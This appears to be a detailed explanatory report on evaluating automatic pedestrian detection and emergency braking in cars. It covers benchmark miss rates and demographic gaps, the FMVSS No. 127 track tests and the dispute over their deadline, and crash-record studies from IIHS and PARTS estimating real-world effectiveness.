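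Li and colleagues rejected generated images for this reason and sorted real photographs by weather instead. They had 277 rainy images and 3,800 dry ones, and could not classify another 1,856. Fog and snow were too rare to study. Real photographs taken in different weather also show different people in different places, so a difference in detection between wet and dry images may not be due to the rain.

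Separate image collections cover low light, but they also have gaps. LLVIP contains scenes recorded between 6 and 10 pm, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that the camera's distance and angle make nearly all its pedestrians appear medium-sized. It therefore does little to test detection of pedestrians who appear small because they are far away or large because they are just in front of the car.

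### Who gets missed

An average can also hide the fact that a detector misses some groups of people much more often than others. The evidence is strongest for children. Brandão (2019) tested the 24 best methods from an older benchmark, and all of them missed children more often than adults (*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*). Li and colleagues confirmed this with eight newer detectors, tested on 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 24% of the adults and 44% of the children, and every one of them did worse on children.

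The 20-point gap understates how much more likely the better detectors were to miss children than adults. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and 5% of adults, a rate about five times as high. At night the average miss rate for children rose to 63%, though this figure is based on only about 70 children.

Li and colleagues suspect that detectors miss children more often because of their size, since children have smaller bounding boxes and the people detectors miss tend to have small ones. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would separate the effect of size from that of other differences, such as proportions or posture. Even if size explained the whole gap, children would still be more likely to be missed on the road, because a child looks smaller in the image than an adult at the same distance.

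The findings on skin tone are less settled. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* raised the question in 2019, using nearby and mostly unobstructed pedestrians. When Li's team first released its results, IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* reported a disparity of 7.52% between light-skinned and dark-skinned people. In the later version of the study, the detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly less often, by an average of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The sample was 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, all from BDD100k. The average is small partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a carmaker would have to check its own detector. RetinaNet missed light-skinned people more often by 3.9 points, while CSP missed dark-skinned people more often by 3.4, although only RetinaNet's gap was significant.

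The detectors missed women about as often as men during the day. At night they missed women more often, by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

The main driving datasets do not separately label people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, so they cannot be used to calculate a miss rate for these people. CityPersons has a separate class for sitting people, so its pedestrian class presumably excludes wheelchair users. Moura (2022) raised the lack of disabled people in such datasets in a brief for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, an American advocacy group. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), the best-known collection of mobility-aid images comes from hospitals and other indoor settings.

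Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, have since published more than 28,000 outdoor images. They trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories, such as a person alone in a wheelchair and a person pushing an empty one. The best detector reached an average precision of 49.5%, a measure that penalises confusing two categories as well as missing somebody. A car needs to brake for people in any of the categories, so the figure is weak evidence about safety. The images also come from a camera four metres up a pole in a car park, and the people in the wheelchairs are graduate students. It is still not known whether detectors in cars miss wheelchair users more often than other people.

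Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture instead. Their detectors tended to miss people standing with their legs together and people seen from the side, which is how most people crossing in front of a car appear to its camera. Hiding the legs hurt detection more than hiding the head. With an ankle out of view, the miss rate rose by more than 30 points for two of the specialist detectors and by about 9 for Cascade R-CNN. Some of that increase must come from the rest of the leg being hidden too, since whatever hides an ankle usually hides more.

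### The person on the bench

All the miss rates so far count people equally. Missing a woman on a park bench 80 m away raises the rate as much as missing a man stepping off the kerb in front of the car, provided both meet the size and visibility rules. Based on figures from Feifel and colleagues, an adult 22 m away is about 190 pixels tall, so the 50-pixel minimum includes adults up to about 84 m away.

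Distant people also make up most of the count. Among the clearly visible pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images, 348 are within about 22 m and 1,269 are farther away. Missing 35 of the 348 nearby people, or one in ten, would add only 2.2 percentage points to the miss rate for the whole group, the same as missing 35 distant people.

Feifel and colleagues print a photograph in which the rules of the reasonable subset exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. A detector could miss that person without any effect on its score.

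### Weighting a miss by its danger

To fix this, Feifel and colleagues sort the true boxes into five categories. Two are for clearly visible people, in the foreground or the background, and three are for people behind objects, behind other people, or behind both. The foreground ends at 22 m, the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road, with some metres in reserve. They keep the formula for the LAMR but calculate the miss rates for one category at a time. A second version also changes the other axis of the curve to count only "ghosts", the false detections unrelated to any person.

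This changes which detector looks best. The averages over eleven training runs for each backbone were:

| Backbone | LAMR, reasonable subset (%) | LAMR, foreground, counting only ghosts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| MDLA | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 1.9 |

MDLA comes second on the standard score and last on the score that focuses on nearby people. FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last to second, and its uncertainty range overlaps with HRNet's. An engineer who used the standard score to choose between MDLA and FPN-ResNet-50 would probably pick the backbone that is worse at detecting people close to the car.

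Feifel and colleagues also looked for a usable threshold, the highest one at which a detector misses as few foreground people as it can. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed somebody in the foreground at a threshold as low as 0.01. Even in the most favourable case, a detector with the best foreground result produced 0.48 ghosts per image, or nearly five a second at ten images a second. If a detector misses none of 348 people, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on its miss rate. Even that limit may be too low, because the team chose the thresholds on these same images.

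In his thesis, Feifel retrained the networks and used the new scores to decide which version to keep. The ghost-only foreground score improved for all four backbones, falling from 0.13% to 0.08% for HRNet. But Feifel counts 416 clearly visible people in the foreground, so missing one person gives a miss rate of 0.24%. An average of 0.08% is possible only if the detector missed nobody at some of the nine points. The average uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the scoring program substitutes a small number, which partly determines the final score. Reporting how many people the detector missed would be clearer at this level.

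The foreground ends at 22 m, which is enough distance to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road but may not be enough from 30 km/h on a slippery one. In that case, the car would have to detect a pedestrian earlier, while the pedestrian still counts as background, where the detectors do worse.

Other researchers weight each person by the danger they are in, not just by distance. In *From evaluation to verification* (2021), Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues proposed relevance metrics tied to the driving task, so that a miss counts for more if the person matters to what the car does next. Their later paper, *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024), checks boxes against optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels between successive images. This adds some of the motion information that a single photograph lacks.

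For each missed object, *EPSM* (2025) combines an estimate of how critical it was to detect the object with an estimate of how badly a collision would injure the person. The first estimate uses several measures, including time to collision, because no single measure works in every scenario. The second comes from a model built on records of real pedestrian accidents.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) shows with an example how far such a score can differ from a standard one. A detector reports five of the nine objects in a street scene, with no false detections. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 100%, and it finds 56% of the objects. Its safety score is 0, because one of the objects it missed is a cyclist whom the car would probably kill in a collision. A score of 0 is reasonable for this scene, but because one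 fatal miss is enough to produce it, a detector that misses one such cyclist scores the same as a detector that misses five.

All these weights depend on assumptions about speed, friction and how people move. An assessor can at least read and dispute those assumptions, whereas the standard score depends on an unstated assumption that everyone is in equal danger.

### What photographs leave out

Benchmarks neither limit nor score the time a detector takes to process an image. Feifel and colleagues ran their detectors on images of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, nearly six times as many pixels as SMIRK's camera delivers. Faster detectors can be much less accurate. A detector in *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) takes only 30 ms per image and has 4.56 million parameters, but its miss rate on CityPersons is 69.27%. That figure may come from a harder subset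 than the reasonable one.

A detector's score on separate photographs also doesn't measure how long a miss lasts or what tracking, radar, lidar and the brakes contribute. A car with a mediocre detector score could therefore stop more reliably than one with an excellent score.

These studies also did not test the detectors in cars on sale. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, acknowledges in The Engineer's *age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems* that carmakers do not release details of their software. But she is "quite sure" that it has the same biases, because carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems. This is plausible for children, since every detector that Brandão and Li's team tested missed them more often than adults. The open detectors are a poor guide to how many people a product misses overall. On the same images, the eight open detectors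 missed anywhere from 5% to 45% of adults, and a carmaker's own training data could make its detector's miss rate much higher or lower.

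## Track tests with pedestrian dummies, and the rules built on them

In a track test, testers drive a real car at a dummy and see whether it stops. The result depends on the camera, the network, the tracker, the braking decision and the brakes together. A test on photographs leaves out most of these. Regulators and consumer bodies like track tests because they work on any car they can buy, without access to the maker's software. They test pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) with a driver who deliberately does nothing to prevent the crash.

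### One run at the dummy

The dummy is a soft figure the size of an adult or a young child. Its legs swing as it moves, and its surface reflects light and radar roughly as a person does. A low platform or a belt moves it, timed so that a car that didn't brake would hit it at a chosen point on the front bumper.

In a night-time crossing test at 60 km/h, the track is dry and unlit, with no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light, about as much as a full moon gives. The driver brings the car up to speed, holds it straight and leaves the headlights on low beam. The run starts 4 s before the expected collision, when the car is 67 m away. The dummy, in dark clothes, walks in from the right at 5 km/h. If the car sounds a warning, the driver lifts off the accelerator but doesn't touch the brake. Instruments record the car's speed and position throughout. In the strictest programmes, the car passes only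 if it never touches the dummy.

Testers vary the test by having the dummy run in from the other side or by hiding a child dummy behind parked cars. In along-road tests, the dummy stands in the lane or walks away from the car.

### The American standard

The strictest of these tests are in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the final rule, explains why the agency wanted a legal requirement. In 2016, 20 manufacturers had promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all their new cars by 2022, and about 90% of the cars built that year had it. But the promise covered only low-speed braking for a vehicle ahead, while most deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h. Consumer ratings had not made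 up for these limits either. NHTSA also doubted that buyers would push carmakers as hard for a function that protects people outside the car as for one that protects its occupants.

According to NHTSA's (2024) reply to the manufacturers' petitions, the standard requires every car to have PAEB that works at any forward speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. This requirement doesn't specify how well PAEB must work, but a second one requires the car to avoid any contact with the dummy in track tests. Those tests only go up to 65 km/h, so between 65 and 73 km/h a car must brake for a pedestrian, but no test checks whether it stops in time. At 73 km/h and above, the standard requires no pedestrian braking.

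| Dummy | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking in from the right, hit a quarter of the way across the car | 10–60 | Day |
| Adult walking in from the right, hit at the car's centre | 10–60 | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
| Adult running in from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
| Child coming from behind parked cars on the right | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
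| Adult walking away along the lane | 10–65 | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |

NHTSA may test at any speed within a range, so a manufacturer can't tune the car for a few round-number speeds. The top speed is higher for the dummy that walks away from the car, but this makes the test little harder, because a car at 65 km/h gains on a person walking at 5 km/h by only 60 km/h.

The darkness tests are the most important part of the standard because, according to NHTSA's final rule, 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Apart from the darkness, they are the easiest pedestrian scenarios, since none includes a child, a runner or an obstructed view.

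### Braking for someone who isn't in the way yet

The crossing tests require more prediction than they seem to. Under the assumptions of the earlier 50 km/h example (0.5 s before the brakes take hold, then deceleration at 8 m/s²), a car at 60 km/h travels 8.3 m before the brakes take hold and 17.4 m while braking, so it needs about 26 m to stop. It would cover that distance in 1.54 s if it didn't brake.

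In 1.54 s, a dummy walking at 5 km/h moves 2.1 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide and would hit the dummy with the centre of its bumper, the dummy has to cross 0.9 m of the car's path before the impact. So when the car has to decide, the walking dummy is still about 1.2 m outside the car's path, and the running dummy is 2.5 m outside it.

A system that waits until the person is in front of the car will fail this test, however good its detector is. To pass, a system must start braking earlier, on the assumption that the person will keep walking. That assumption is always correct on the track because the dummy never hesitates. But adults on city streets often walk up to the kerb and stop, and a system tuned to brake early will sometimes brake for them.

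### Needless braking, and a lamp that may stay off

FMVSS No. 127 has two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate that strongly reflects radar, like those used to cover trenches in roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. In both, the car travels at 80 km/h and fails if its system adds braking of 0.25 g or more, enough to slow it by about 9 km/h every second.

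Neither test includes a pedestrian. A dummy that walks to the edge of the lane and stops would test the bet described above, but the standard has no such scenario. The two tests are also far too short to measure how often a car brakes needlessly. A system that did so once in every 500 hours of driving would annoy many drivers and could cause crashes, yet it would almost certainly pass both tests, which last only a few seconds. The tests can detect a car that brakes for one of two well-known triggers, but other evidence of needless braking has to come from drivers' complaints and crash records.

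The standard also requires a lamp to warn the driver. According to NHTSA's reply to the petitions, the lamp must light when a malfunction leaves the system unable to meet the standard, even if the only cause is a blocked sensor. Mud blocking the camera should therefore switch it on. The lamp must also light when the system reduces its own performance below the level the standard requires.

A functional insufficiency probably won't trigger a warning to the driver, because the system has no sign that anything is wrong when the network misses a pedestrian. Detector engineers worry most about this kind of failure.

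### The manufacturers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. They mainly objected that no car could reliably meet the no-contact requirement. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it avoided the target in, for example, five out of seven runs.

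The Alliance relied mostly on NHTSA's own data for its case. No car in the agency's 2020 research had met all the requirements. In its tests of model-year 2023 cars, only one avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and it still failed some runs in the hardest condition. The Alliance also pointed out that three cars NHTSA had tested between 16 and 40 km/h varied by at least 0.15 s in how long before the collision they began to brake.

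At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 m in 0.15 s. A car that would have stopped right at the dummy will hit it at about 19 km/h if it brakes 0.15 s later, well above the 10 km/h that the manufacturers wanted NHTSA to allow. To be safe, a manufacturer has to make the car brake earlier than it usually needs to, which leads to more needless braking.

NHTSA rejected both requests. It replied that one of the tested cars had met the requirements although nobody had designed it to, and that this car cost less than the average new car. The agency can issue standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, so it doesn't have to wait until every car can comply. It also held that manufacturers are responsible for variation between cars of the same model, as with every other safety standard, and that the rule leaves them free to choose when their cars brake.

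It also cited progress in an IIHS test at 70 km/h with a stationary car as the target. The share of cars that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in 2024. This is good evidence that automatic braking was improving quickly, but rather weak evidence about how it performs with pedestrians in the dark.

The dispute over repeat runs is partly about arithmetic. The pedestrian test table has 12 combinations of scenario and lighting. Suppose a car has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the dummy on each run, whatever the combination, and that runs are independent.

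| Rule | Chance of passing all 12 |
|---|---|
| One run each, no contact | 28% |
| Five clean runs out of seven each | 73% |

The manufacturers' version would pass this car nearly three times out of four, although the car hits one dummy in ten, so NHTSA had good reason to refuse that version. But the manufacturers also have a point about the risk of selling a car that then fails the test. To have a 95% chance of passing 12 single runs, a car has to avoid the dummy in 99.6% of all runs, and NHTSA may run more than 12.

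NHTSA conceded some details. It corrected the tolerances in the hidden-child scenario, which had made the test harder than intended for very narrow cars. But it refused to allow a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic braking, or to specify a procedure for testing the malfunction lamp.

### A deadline that may move

NHTSA's 2023 proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, would have applied most of the requirements about three years after the final rule and all of them after four. The final rule instead gave large manufacturers until 1 September 2029, more than five years. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the long wait unnecessary (Carrier Management, 2024). His institute had asked for the darkness tests after finding that existing systems performed poorly at night.

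The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents manufacturers, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the new administration asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule, and that the court agreed in February. The deadline stayed in force, but The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that by September 2025 NHTSA was planning to give manufacturers two more years.

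On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as done, but the text describes a proposed rule that is open for comment for 60 days after publication. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* also presented it as done, as did Land Line. Until NHTSA issues a final rule, the deadline for large manufacturers remains September 2029.

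NHTSA's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". It cites preliminary tests from its consumer programme, in which model-year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates and doesn't separate the pedestrian tests from those with a vehicle ahead. If separate results showed that most cars stop for the dummy in the dark but hit a stationary car at 100 km/h, NHTSA could delay the vehicle requirement and keep the pedestrian one.

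The deadline is unusually strict because American law makes manufacturers certify their own cars and bars them from selling any they can't certify. NHTSA worries in its notice, as quoted by Land Line, that the present timetable could leave some vehicles "prohibited from sale", and adds that manufacturers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale. Both concerns are reasonable, but they applied equally in 2024, when NHTSA told manufacturers that its data showed compliance by 2029 was practicable.

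The substance of the standard may also change. NHTSA is asking for data on whether the requirements are practicable, on false activations, and on the dangers of unexpected braking. The proposal also includes tolerances for test speeds and a procedure for checking that a car detects malfunctions, which is close to what the agency refused two years earlier.

Safety groups objected at once. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The group found it particularly odd to delay the rule while the government was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) also opposed the delay.

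Manufacturers welcomed the proposal to give them until 2031 but want the standard itself changed. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, as warning that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably, and that manufacturers might withdraw some models. The group's main example, however, is the requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, not a pedestrian requirement. NHTSA had estimated that the standard's vehicle and pedestrian requirements together would save at least 362 lives and cost $354 million a year.

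### Europe's rules and the consumer ratings

European law is more lenient. UN Regulation No. 152, the technical basis for the European Union's requirement, covers pedestrians at car speeds between 20 and 60 km/h. In its track test, a dummy crosses at 5 km/h in daylight. The car has to avoid the dummy at the lower speeds, but at the higher ones it may hit it at a reduced speed. Testers run each scenario twice and may add a third run if one of the two fails, as long as no more than a tenth of all the pedestrian runs fail. Manufacturers may also fit a control that turns the system off until the car is next started.

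ISO 19237, from 2017, is a voluntary standard for systems that detect pedestrians and brake for them. Its stated purpose is to make unavoidable collisions less severe, so it too is much weaker than a no-contact rule.

Consumer programmes test more than the law requires to tell good cars from mediocre ones. Euro NCAP, the European programme, has tested pedestrian braking in darkness since 2018. Its tests also include cars that turn at a junction into the path of a dummy and cars that reverse into one, neither of which FMVSS No. 127 covers. A car can earn some points by slowing down without stopping, so a car with five stars may have hit several dummies.

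| | Darkness | Success means | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS No. 127 | Yes | No contact | The car may not be sold |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | No | No contact at lower speeds, a slower impact at higher ones | No type approval |
| Euro NCAP | Yes | Points for avoiding the dummy or slowing | A lower rating |

The American consumer programme, the New Car Assessment Program, has only just added tests of pedestrian braking. NHTSA approved the tests in late 2024 for model-year 2026 cars, then postponed them by a year (NHTSA, 2025). According to The Spokesman-Review, manufacturers had complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian crash test procedures and that very few cars would qualify for the top ratings.

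Sowetan's *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026) reports NHTSA's announcement in May 2026 that the Tesla Model Y, if built on or after 12 November 2025, was the first vehicle to pass the new tests, which also cover lane keeping and blind spots. The consumer tests are therefore achievable, but passing them doesn't establish that the car meets FMVSS No. 127, which has its own tests. Nor does it mean that other cars failed, since manufacturers had little reason to hurry once NHTSA had postponed the programme.

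### Night, and reflective strips

Insurers and motoring bodies have published more useful numbers on night performance than regulators have. In 2022, when IIHS first rated PAEB in the dark, four of 23 models earned the top grade, and more than half got the lowest grade or no credit.

AAA's tests indicate how much the scenario matters, even in daylight. In 2019 it drove four cars at dummies at 32 km/h. In these daytime runs, the cars hit an adult crossing in plain view 60% of the time and a child coming out from between two parked cars 89% of the time. Cars have improved at night since then, but they still hit two dummies in five in AAA's night tests.

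In a 2025 study of reflective clothing, IIHS also dressed an adult dummy in different outfits and drove three cars from model year 2023 at it in the dark, at 40 km/h, as it crossed their path. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once in the whole series. Those rates cover every outfit, including plain black, so they don't isolate the effect of the reflective material. The gap between the Subaru and the other two is still remarkable, since all three were popular cars of the same class and model year.

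The trouble with reflective strips is probably that they shine in headlights while the body around them stays dark, so the camera records a few bright bars that don't look much like a person. The track result fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because the car would also hit the dummy if the detector found it and a later step discarded the detection.

FMVSS No. 127 has no test with reflective clothing, so a car could pass all of its darkness tests and still fail to brake for a road worker in a safety vest.

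### A known dummy on an empty track

The great strength of track tests is that other people can repeat them. NHTSA specifies the dummy's size, posture, colours, radar reflection and leg movement so that two laboratories get the same result from the same car. Disputes are then about the requirements rather than what happened in the test. Track tests also show directly whether the car hits the dummy, so nobody has to guess how a log-average miss rate translates into collisions.

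But because the tests are repeatable, every manufacturer knows exactly what the dummy looks like and how it will move, and can photograph it thousands of times for the training data. Even without cheating, engineers who work for years to pass a test will fix the failures they see in it, and the detector may end up better at finding the dummy than at finding people. The SMIRK filter's trouble with the construction worker shows how small a variation in clothing can disrupt a network. FMVSS No. 127 uses an adult dummy and a child dummy, both upright, able-bodied and in ordinary clothes, with nobody else on the road. A car that stops for them may not stop for a wheelchair user or for a man who has fallen in the street.

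The number of runs is small too. By the formula behind the 3/*n* rule, 12 runs without a hit are compatible with a true hit rate of up to 22%. A car that hits the dummy in 5% of runs has a roughly even chance of completing all 12 without a hit. Many manufacturers also now update the software over the air, and a pass may no longer hold after an update.

A failed run is hard to interpret from outside. If a car hits the crossing dummy at 20 km/h, the detector may have found the dummy late, or it may have found it immediately but the tracker needed three more images to confirm it. The system may also have predicted that the dummy would stop at the edge of the lane, or the brakes may have built up pressure slowly. The instruments record when the car began to slow, which rules out some of these explanations, but they don't record what the detector reported. The manufacturer can look that up in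 the car's logs if it stored them, but the regulator sees only the test results.

A PAEB test measures only an automated driving system's last-resort braking, because the test holds the car at a constant speed until the final second, so the system can't slow down early for the parked cars.

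## Crash records of cars on the road

Track tests use dummies, but police and insurance records cover many of the pedestrians hit on real streets. These records don't show how many more pedestrians cars would have hit without PAEB, so researchers estimate that number by comparing cars with and without the system.

### Cars with PAEB and cars without it

Comparing totals would be misleading, because one group may contain more cars, or cars that people drive further. Researchers therefore divide each group's pedestrian crashes by a measure of exposure, which is roughly how much chance the cars had to hit someone. One measure is the total number of years of insurance cover. Another is the number of times other vehicles ran into the cars from behind. That happens more often the more a car is on the road, but it shouldn't depend on whether the car has PAEB. Statisticians call this second method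 quasi-induced exposure:

Reduction = 1 − (pedestrian crashes ÷ rear impacts, with PAEB) / (pedestrian crashes ÷ rear impacts, without PAEB)

In the invented example below, most of the cars with PAEB belong to people in the suburbs, where there are fewer pedestrians to hit.

| | Pedestrian crashes | Rear impacts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, with PAEB | 48 | 600 | 0.08 |
| City, without | 240 | 2,400 | 0.10 |
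| Suburbs, with PAEB | 56 | 1,400 | 0.04 |
| Suburbs, without | 80 | 1,600 | 0.05 |
| Both, with PAEB | 104 | 2,000 | 0.052 |
| Both, without | 320 | 4,000 | 0.08 |

In the example, PAEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 20% in both the city and the suburbs. The totals show a 35% reduction because they also include the effect of differences in where the owners live. Real studies use regression to adjust for many such differences at once, including the driver's age, the state and the lighting. Even with 424 pedestrian crashes in the example, the 20% estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 37% reduction to a 1% increase.

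Rear impacts are not a perfect measure either. If PAEB sometimes brakes needlessly, other drivers will run into equipped cars more often, and these extra crashes would make PAEB look more effective. With 5% more rear impacts among the equipped cars, the estimated reduction in the example would rise from 20% to 24%.

### A third fewer crashes, except in the dark

The 27% estimate above comes from Cicchino (2022), *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*. Cicchino, who works at IIHS, studied models from 2017 to 2020 on which PAEB was optional, to compare otherwise identical cars with and without it. Her crash reports came from 18 states. She used both measures of exposure and adjusted for how well each car's headlights light the road, since better headlights might prevent crashes by themselves.

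The two methods gave similar answers: 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 29% to 30% fewer that caused an injury. The whole study covered nearly 1,500 crashes, but only about 650 had enough detail to compare conditions. For those, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) gives these results:

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
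|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 33% |
| Dark without street lighting | None found |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | None found |
| Car turning | None found |

The missing benefit at high speed isn't necessarily the detector's fault, because owners' manuals often state that the system doesn't operate at such speeds.

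The result for unlit roads matters most. *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), in which IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute asked NHTSA to require PAEB that works at night, reports that 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark without lighting, compared with 14% of all pedestrian crashes. But if Cicchino's 650 crashes had the same mix of lighting conditions as crashes nationally, only about 90 of them happened on unlit roads. With so few crashes, a real reduction of 25% could easily go undetected. The track tests make a weak effect in the dark plausible, but they don't show that the effect is zero.

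Earlier studies of single manufacturers gave mixed results. HLDI found that Subarus with the system had 35% fewer injury claims of the kind that usually follow a pedestrian crash than Subarus without it. In these claims, someone outside the car claims for an injury but nobody claims for damage to another vehicle. Studies of General Motors and Toyota cars found reductions of 14% and 16%, neither statistically significant. All these figures are far below what engineers had thought possible, as Cicchino cites a 2019 estimate that an optimally designed system could cut the risk of pedestrian deaths by 84% to 87%.

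### A much smaller effect in a much larger sample

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), run jointly by carmakers and NHTSA, has far more data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, does the analysis. For the PARTS study *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), nine manufacturers supplied equipment lists for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE used vehicle identification numbers to match these cars to police reports from 16 states. It found 17,220 cars that had hit and injured someone outside a vehicle, 4,173 of which had PAEB.

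The table sets the results beside those from IIHS. A negative number means an increase in crashes.

| Source | Crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS and HLDI | Serious or fatal, per insured year | 21% | −9% to 43% |
| IIHS and HLDI | Serious or fatal, against rear impacts | 3% | −56% to 40% |
| PARTS | Any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| PARTS | Moderate injury or worse | 7.9% | 2.1% to 13.3% |
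| PARTS | Serious or fatal | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

The two sources don't conflict on serious and fatal crashes, because the IIHS intervals are so wide. For all injury crashes, Cicchino's estimated reduction of 29% to 30% is more than three times the PARTS estimate and well above the top of the PARTS interval. A weakness in the PARTS method can't fully explain the difference, because PARTS used the same method and data to find that ordinary automatic braking cuts crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%.

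Part of the gap arises because PARTS also counts cyclists and people on scooters, and many systems were not built to brake for them. But this probably does not explain the whole gap. If PAEB prevented 30% of pedestrian crashes and none of the others, the average would be 8.5% only if pedestrians made up fewer than three in ten of the victims, which is implausible.

The choice of cars probably matters more. Buyers who pay extra for PAEB may be more careful drivers, and adjusting for age and gender wouldn't remove that difference, so Cicchino's estimate may be too high. PARTS also includes many cars with PAEB as standard equipment, but those cars tend to be newer, and newer cars have fewer crashes anyway. For model years from 2020, when few cars without the system remained, PARTS assumes that this trend continued in a straight line and subtracts it. If the trend flattened, PARTS has subtracted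 too much and its estimate is too low.

These adjustments have a large effect. In the tables of PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with PAEB make up 25% of those that hit someone and 32% of those that another vehicle hit from behind. Without adjustment, these shares give a reduction of 29%. The 2026 report uses a smaller set of crashes than the 2025 one, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the unadjusted reduction seems to have causes other than PAEB.

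The lower estimate is more credible because the carmakers' own partnership published it, and carmakers would presumably like the benefit to be large. Together, the two studies suggest a reduction of somewhere between a tenth and a quarter.

### Lighting, children and teenagers

In the August report, PARTS looked for conditions in which equipped cars make up an unusually large share of the cars that hit someone, which might mean that PAEB works less well in those conditions. PARTS had complete records for 7,447 crashes. The report doesn't estimate how many crashes PAEB prevents.

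PARTS found no statistically significant difference by lighting, but calculates that it would have needed about 10,900 crashes to detect a difference of the size it saw. The raw shares show a reduction of 25% in daylight and 29% in the dark without street lighting, unlike the pattern IIHS found. However, these figures include the effects of every other advantage of newer cars, such as better headlights, which would help most on unlit roads. Cicchino's result is therefore still the better evidence on darkness, though her sample was small.

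The age of the person outside the car made a significant difference. Equipped cars made up 29% of the cars that hit teenagers aged 15 to 19 and people over 65, compared with 25% overall. PARTS can't explain the result for teenagers, but suggests that they may take more risks or appear in front of the car with less warning.

For children aged 4 to 9 the share was only 21%. The benchmark studies would suggest the opposite, since every open detector tested on children missed them more often than adults. But the 21% comes from about 48 crashes of equipped cars, and no figure compares how often each kind of car drives near children, so the detectors may still be worse at finding them.

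### Old cars and few deaths

Crash records are the only evidence so far that measures injuries prevented among real people, but they lag years behind the newest cars. The August 2026 report covers crashes only through September 2023, and older models dominate it because a 2015 car had eight years to crash and a 2023 car had less than two. The newest cars in Cicchino's study were from 2020. David Aylor, who runs the IIHS tests, said in 2022 that the systems that did best at night on the track were "too new to be included" in her study. The records so far can't show whether the large gains AAA measured in its night tests between 2019 and 2025 have prevented any injuries.

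Fatal crashes are too rare for a separate estimate, even in the PARTS data. When the analysts tried to separate them from crashes with serious injuries, the results were unstable. The analysts plan to use the national register of fatal crashes instead.

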